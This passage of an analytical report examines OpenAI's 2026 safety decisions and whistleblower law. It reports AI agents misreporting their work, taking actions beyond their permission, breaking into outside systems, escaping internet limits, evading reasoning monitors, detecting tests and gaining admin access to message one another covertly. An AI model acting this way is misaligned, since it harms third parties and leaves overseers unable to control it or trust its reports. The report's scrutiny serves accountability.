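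He also concluded that "stronger incentives for safety" have to come "from outside the company". This follows from his own experience. He drafted the framework but seldom had time to think about major changes, so staff are unlikely to create that time for themselves.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI has defended iterative deployment for years, and the case for it is strong. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company argued that a gradual transition gives people, governments and institutions time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. If a developer worked in secret for five years and then released the result, the changes to society and the developer's mistakes would all come at once.

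Nobody can anticipate what hundreds of millions of people will do with a model. A few dozen testers with two weeks will miss problems that users find on the first day. OpenAI can release a model with limited powers, watch how people use it, and extend those powers as the company learns, so that early failures are small. Models can also recognise tests, which strengthens the case for gradual release in one respect, because their behaviour in real use may then be better evidence than their behaviour in a laboratory.

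The method worked fairly well in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users noticed, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, that it had launched the update anyway because user trials looked good, and that it had no specific test for flattery. It promised to add one and to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good.

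That failure was easy to learn from because users saw it at once, most of the harm was limited, OpenAI could restore the old version, and a test for flattery also works on later models. Other failures lack some or all of these features.

| Failure | When OpenAI would notice | Can anyone undo the harm? | Would the lesson help next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters its users | Within days | Mostly | Yes |
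| Agents break into outside systems | Perhaps months later | Partly; the victims can repair systems but not recover secrets | Partly; a better hacker may find another way in |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Perhaps only after an attack | No | Yes, but too late for the victims |
| A model behaves well until people can no longer control it | Perhaps too late | Perhaps not | There may be no next time |

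The second row describes OpenAI's position in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents. By early October it had notified over 100 institutions. The Wikimedia Foundation says that agents it believes OpenAI was running edited its wikis without approval, and that their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. A company cannot learn from a failure it has not noticed, and it may already be training its next model before it notices.

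Even when OpenAI notices its failures, it has to learn from them fast enough to keep up with growing capability. Suppose a company halves its number of serious incidents each year, from eight to four to two to one, while the average damage per incident triples each year, from $1 million to $27 million. Its total annual damage rises from $8 million to $27 million, even though it is learning quickly by any ordinary standard. If the average damage only doubled each year, the total would stay flat. So even if failures are growing, as Robinson claims, whether total damage rises depends on how fast OpenAI is reducing their number, which nobody outside the company can measure yet.

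His criticism also doesn't quite fit his best example. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, and the model that got around its internet limits was still in training. OpenAI could stop releasing models to the public and still have both accidents. They exposed a weakness in how it builds and tests models, where the usual benefits of iterative deployment (feedback from users, time for society to adapt) hardly apply.

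### Why OpenAI withheld the model

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026). The company dropped the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing.

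Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor on deception and on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It would also push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Each problem makes the other more dangerous. An engineer might ask an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent might change a shared database to make the test pass. If it reports only that the test now passes, the engineer may not know to reverse the change until something else breaks.

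OpenAI confirmed the cancellation after the Journal published its story (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain had given the Journal an interview, so the timing is not evidence that a leak forced the company to confirm it. The New York Times also reported that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. But the Times also relied on Jain, so its report does not independently confirm what the tests found.

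It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, but under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides on releases. None of the framework's thresholds covers lying to users or exceeding instructions. The closest thing to a published rule was OpenAI's 2025 promise that deception could block a launch, but OpenAI did not specify what level of deception would do so.

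### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company reported that on most of its alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, released in September. But they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests progress on the second of GPT-6.1's problems.

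The honesty results were less reassuring. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This resembles the fault that contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1, though OpenAI may have found it milder or rarer in the new models. The company added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. These don't change the model's underlying tendency, so developers who build their own tools on the model may need to add similar instructions.

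According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the release, also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This is a reason to trust the scores less, because if a model behaves better when it detects a test, an unchanged score could hide a decline. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings, which it could have left out without anyone noticing.

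Both decisions are consistent with a standard that requires each new model to be roughly as well aligned as the one before it. Such a standard catches regressions like GPT-6.1's. But a model that exceeds its instructions once in a thousand tasks does more damage when it can work unsupervised for a day rather than an hour, so the risk could rise with every release even if every model met the standard. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to require better behaviour from each more capable model.

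### What the cancellation says about authority

The cancellation is probably the best evidence from 2026 that safety staff at OpenAI could change a commercial decision. Researchers found a problem shortly before a planned launch, and the company cancelled it. In 2024, by contrast, employees had complained that testing was rushed, and in 2025 the company had released the flattering update despite its testers' doubts. Its decision to withhold a more capable model from paying customers counts against the view that safety work at OpenAI is only for show.

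Canceling the release did only moderate harm to OpenAI's business, however. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and already on sale, and a better model arrived about two months after the cancellation. OpenAI lost some revenue and momentum, but it did not have to go a year without responding to a rival's model. It also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 back, since businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The safety staff's authority would face a much harder test if a model had a dangerous ability that customers would never encounter.

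The summer's incidents and the scrutiny that followed probably influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1. Its 2025 promise suggests that it might have done so anyway, because deception was already supposed to block a launch. But failures of scope authorisation had just led OpenAI's agents into other organisations' computers, and after the Hugging Face incident a similar accident in a released product would have been extremely hard to defend. OpenAI also said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, so GPT-6.1 may have failed a test that an earlier model would not have faced.

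That does not make the decision less sincere, since a company with a good safety culture should become stricter after an accident, but it leaves open how long the strictness will last. A cancellation in a quiet year, with a competitor ahead and no journalists asking about rogue agents, would be much stronger evidence of lasting strictness. Outsiders also cannot tell how unusual this cancellation was, because they would not know if a company had dropped a model it never announced.

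OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered Robinson partly by pointing to such decisions: "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." This is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but Robinson's complaint was mainly about earlier decisions on whom to hire, how to contain a model in training and how long to plan before building a stronger one. OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra by the time researchers tested it. Cancelling the launch protected customers, but any employee who kept using the model would have faced the same deception and disregard for instructions. Jain appeared to recognise this, telling reporters, according to Ray, that OpenAI wanted to develop its models safely inside the company as well as in the products it sells.

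The most useful internal documents for judging how much authority the safety staff had would be the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on GPT-6.1, the pass marks for both tests with the dates OpenAI set them, and any messages in which product managers asked for an exception. The safety staff had real power over the launch if OpenAI set the pass marks before seeing the scores and then refused the managers' requests for an exception. If OpenAI set the pass marks after seeing the scores, the decision may have depended on which people took part in it.

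## Legal protection for staff who report AI risks, and official inquiries

In most of the United States, OpenAI could lawfully dismiss an employee for showing such documents to an official unless the documents revealed a breach of the law. A company can rush its tests, or train a model whose goals nobody can check, without breaking any law.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken the law. Private companies' staff must rely on statutes that mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, applies to employees in every industry, but only when they reasonably believe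 they are reporting a violation of law.

Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting staff who warn of dangers even when no law has been broken, or by making safety promises legally binding so that staff can report a broken promise as a violation. California has partly done both.

### What California's SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days.

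Because these are legal duties, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of them. For example, an accountant who learns that the company skipped a test it promised in its framework can tell a state agency, even though safety isn't part of an accountant's job.

SB 53 also protects staff who warn about dangers when no law has been broken, but only if the person is a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a theft of model weights that causes damage, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's monitoring. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could read the definition of "covered employee" broadly enough to include everyone in information security, or so narrowly that it covers only part of the safety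 team.

The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

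- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very serious harms. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however large. Hundreds of deaths that happen separately over several months do not count either, because they do not come from a single incident.

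Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks, but an engineer who predicted only a break-in at one company would have struggled to show a risk of $1 billion in damage. The claim would have been stronger if the engineer had argued that the same agents could reach a hospital or a power grid, or had found that OpenAI had broken a promise in its framework. Such a violation is reportable regardless of the damage it might cause.

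California's SB 53 lets the employees it covers report a danger before it has hurt anyone. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* was therefore too pessimistic in describing the law as offering no protection before harm occurs. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the law uses them to define which employees it covers. The law also requires reasonable cause rather than proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy overstated the problem when she told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". But few people could say with confidence whether a new kind of failure would injure 40 people or 60, and a cautious employee might keep quiet for that reason.

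A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. For violations of law, section 1102.5 also protects reports to other government agencies and testimony to a public body holding an inquiry. Neither provision lists journalists, outside assessors or the general public as recipients.

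Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any who are accused in the report. This is stricter than OpenAI's policy, under which compliance staff decide which reports go to the board. LawAI sees a weakness in the law because an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who honestly but carelessly misreads a test result could use the channel properly, be identified through a leak, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company then dismissed them.

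### What a whistleblower can win

Suppose a covered engineer warns the attorney general on Monday and the company dismisses her on Friday, citing false expense claims. In court, she only has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Employees can rarely see the messages in which managers discussed them, so this rule could decide many cases.

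The engineer can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. The court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant one. The order stays in force if the company appeals. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

California's Labor Commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, an amount that a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes. A company that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. A lawsuit by the employee is the greater deterrent to retaliation, since a court could award damages as well as legal costs.

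A report may achieve little even when the law protects the person who makes it. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Each year from January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about the employee reports that the attorney general's office has reviewed. None of the leading companies publishes how many internal reports it receives, so this may be the first official indication of how often their staff raise such concerns.

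### Four cases under SB 53

The table applies SB 53's special protection for covered employees to four people, using only public facts and assuming California law governed their employment. Kokotajlo left OpenAI before the law existed, so his column is hypothetical.

| Condition | Kokotajlo | Coxon | Robinson | Korbak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job involved the risk of critical safety incidents | Unclear | Probably fails | Probably met | Probably met |
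| Reported a specific catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | Probably fails | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Told someone the law lists | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails for METR; may be met for his managers |
| Company punished him for the report | Unclear | Fails | Fails | Dismissed, but the reason is disputed |

SB 53 might not have covered Kokotajlo at all. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at roughly a fifth of the law's threshold, so he would have been covered only if OpenAI had begun a much larger training run by April 2024. His work on forecasting and policy might count as assessing risk. But his statement that he had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave around the time of AGI was public and identified no specific danger.

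SB 53 would have limited OpenAI's exit agreement only in part. The law forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but not contracts that stop the employee from criticising the company in a newspaper. It also would not have removed OpenAI's threat to the equity of departing employees who refused to sign, because refusing to sign does not count as reporting a danger.

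Coxon's case is the weakest of the four, although he warned of human extinction. He trained models and had no known responsibility for safety incidents. He feared that AI would escape human control, which is one of the three kinds of catastrophe in the statute, but a forecast about the whole industry may not be "specific" enough. He did not accuse Anthropic of a violation. He posted his warning on X rather than sending it to a public body, and Anthropic did not punish him for it, since he resigned. He later testified to the New York City Council, which is a public body, but section 1102.5 would protect that testimony only if it disclosed a violation of law. If Anthropic had promised in its framework that people would check AI-written code, his remark that they barely do so could have described a reportable violation.

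The law probably covers Robinson's job, since he oversaw OpenAI's launch safety reports. He also described a specific failure, in which a monitor alerted staff when it should have shut a model down. This could count as a violation, depending on what OpenAI had promised, or as a catastrophic danger, depending on what the model could have done. But he published his account in The Atlantic, which is not among the recipients the law lists, and he reported no retaliation. His claim would be much stronger if he had reported the failure to the attorney general while still at OpenAI and the company had then dismissed him.

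Korbak is the only one of the four who was dismissed. He researched monitoring models, so he was probably a covered employee under SB 53. But he says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and the law does not protect such communication. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, but the law's provision for people with authority to investigate applies only to other covered employees, and METR's staff do not work for OpenAI.

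Korbak might have a claim if he also told his managers about a specific catastrophic danger, for example from models becoming harder to monitor. He would have to show that telling them contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him for mishandling information anyway. Korbak's own explanation makes such a claim harder, because the law does not cover the conduct he says OpenAI punished.

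In all four cases, legal protection depends on who receives the report. Suppose an engineer writes a memo showing that the company skipped a test its framework required. California law protects her from retaliation if she sends it to the attorney general. SB 53 doesn't protect her if she sends it to METR or a reporter, and the company may be able to sue her for breach of confidentiality. She therefore has a strong legal reason to go to the attorney general, even though a reporter might get a response much sooner.

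### European rules

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive would protect some of these people better. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. LawAI notes that it also protects family members, while SB 53 does not. This matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

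The directive covers breaches of law, not danger alone. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure, so many bad safety decisions could be breaches. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and may go to an authority without telling the company first.

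The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, as OpenAI acknowledges in its policy for its European staff. A person who reports to an authority must normally give it three months to act before going public. They need not wait if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent, or that the authority would not deal with the breach or could not protect them from retaliation. Robinson's article might have met one of these conditions if European law had applied to him and he had described a breach. A private assessor is not an authority under the directive either, so Korbak would still have had difficulty claiming protection.

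The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can send it documents in any official EU language and answer the office's questions through an encrypted inbox without giving their names. The tool offered confidentiality, but the EU's whistleblower directive did not protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act until August 2026.

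The directive takes effect through each member country's laws, so a researcher employed in Paris or Dublin can rely on it much more easily than a colleague in San Francisco who works on the same model.

### New York and the federal bill

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law, in June 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the original version's section protecting employees, contractors and subcontractors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

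Staff in New York lost less than this suggests, because the state's general whistleblower law already protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers contractors and employees who don't work on safety and, as LawAI notes, applies even when the danger is to a single person. It protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, but not to a newspaper. An engineer who reports that a model might injure ten people is therefore better protected in New York than in California, where most of the leading American companies are based.

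Congress could give staff in every state similar protection. Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect internal and external reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also stop companies from using clauses signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

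Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, concluded that the bill already has most of what a strong law needs, though they suggested changes to its scope, penalties, remedies and reporting channels. They work for groups that campaign for such laws, but the bill's central standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and courts have not required those employees to predict a catastrophe.

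The bill has wide support but has made little progress. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had endorsed it. In January 2026, the National Whistleblower Center described it as stalled in committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it there in July. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this route the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

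Broader AI laws could strengthen or weaken whistleblower protections. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, includes its own. But several proposals would override state AI laws, and a badly written one could remove California's protections without replacing them. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported in October that many Democrats rejected the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws. Hashim and Irwin expected none of the broad AI bills then under discussion to pass in 2026.

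### Trade secrets, bad faith and contractors

SB 53 protects reports to officials and inside the company, but not publication. This is the strongest reply to AI companies' fear that whistleblower laws will expose their secrets. Employee reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to another part of government.

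This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since a state agency can leak or be hacked. An employee can usually describe a danger without handing over the model or its code. A government that wants such reports needs somewhere secure to keep them.

The companies also worry that employees could abuse the protection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might "take advantage of this in an unfair way to the companies". For example, an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could file a report and then claim retaliation.

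The law has some defence against this. An employee who invents a danger is not protected, because they have no reasonable cause to believe in it. Temporary court orders do not stop a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct. A manager who recorded an employee's poor work before the report should be able to prove that the company would have dismissed them anyway. The high standard of proof will sometimes make a company keep a bad employee or pay a settlement. But without it, a company could dismiss an honest whistleblower and defeat their claim by finding almost any other fault.

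Other critics object that SB 53 protects too few people, and especially that it excludes contractors. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed them. Companies often hire contractors to find weaknesses in their models by attacking them, so contractors may be the first to see a dangerous ability. They are also easier to dismiss than employees.

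One defence of the narrow version is that safety staff make better-informed reports. This might justify leaving out a contractor who designs the company's offices, but not one who tests whether its models can help someone make biological weapons. Federal laws already protect contractors who report hazards in the aviation, car and rail industries, according to the San Francisco Public Press, so covering contractors would not place an unusual burden on AI companies. For now, a contractor who works full-time for one company could argue in court that they are an employee, but they would have to risk reporting before knowing whether the court would agree.

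### What official inquiries can compel

Legal protection lets employees report what they know, but they may know only part of what happened. An engineer may know that a test failed but not have seen the messages in which executives decided to ignore it. Copying those messages could break the law or a contract. Investigators with the power to demand documents can get the messages directly from the company.

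In September 2026 a Senate subcommittee under Josh Hawley was investigating how OpenAI had handled the attack on Hugging Face. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quotes a letter to Altman in which Hawley alleges that OpenAI knew by May that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards. According to the letter, on 26 June the agents found a way to gain administrator access to OpenAI's software repository manager and used it to leave messages for one another. Hawley also alleges that between 4 and 7 July, OpenAI's leaders rebuilt a compromised server and "approved restarting evaluations without understanding what the agents were doing".

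Hawley called this reckless. The dates alone do not establish that, because they do not show what the leaders had been told or what precautions they took before restarting. Internal messages, the approval and a list of who objected would help answer the question. METR's investigation covered too short a period to settle it.

Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from complying with a subpoena, and lying to Congress is a crime. But letters and invitations are not legally binding, so Altman could decline to appear at the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September.

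The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

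The FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands, so it could obtain evidence that staff have no right to take with them, such as incident logs, drafts of public statements and the warnings that executives received. But its inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices. If a company told customers that a safeguard worked when its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC would have a clear case. If the company honestly disclosed a serious risk and kept building the model, the case would be much harder, because the FTC, like whistleblowers, needs a breach of law.

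The FTC also generally keeps the documents it collects confidential during an investigation, so the public may learn nothing from them unless the agency brings a case or reaches a settlement. A Senate committee, by contrast, can question witnesses in public and publish its findings.

Both kinds of inquiry work better with help from staff, because an employee might know the date of a crucial meeting that investigators could otherwise have to find in millions of pages of documents. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger to "a federal authority". The statute does not define that term, which clearly includes the FTC but less certainly includes a Senate subcommittee. An employee who wanted to help Hawley would be safer if they also reported a violation of law, since section 1102.5 protects testimony to a public body conducting an inquiry.
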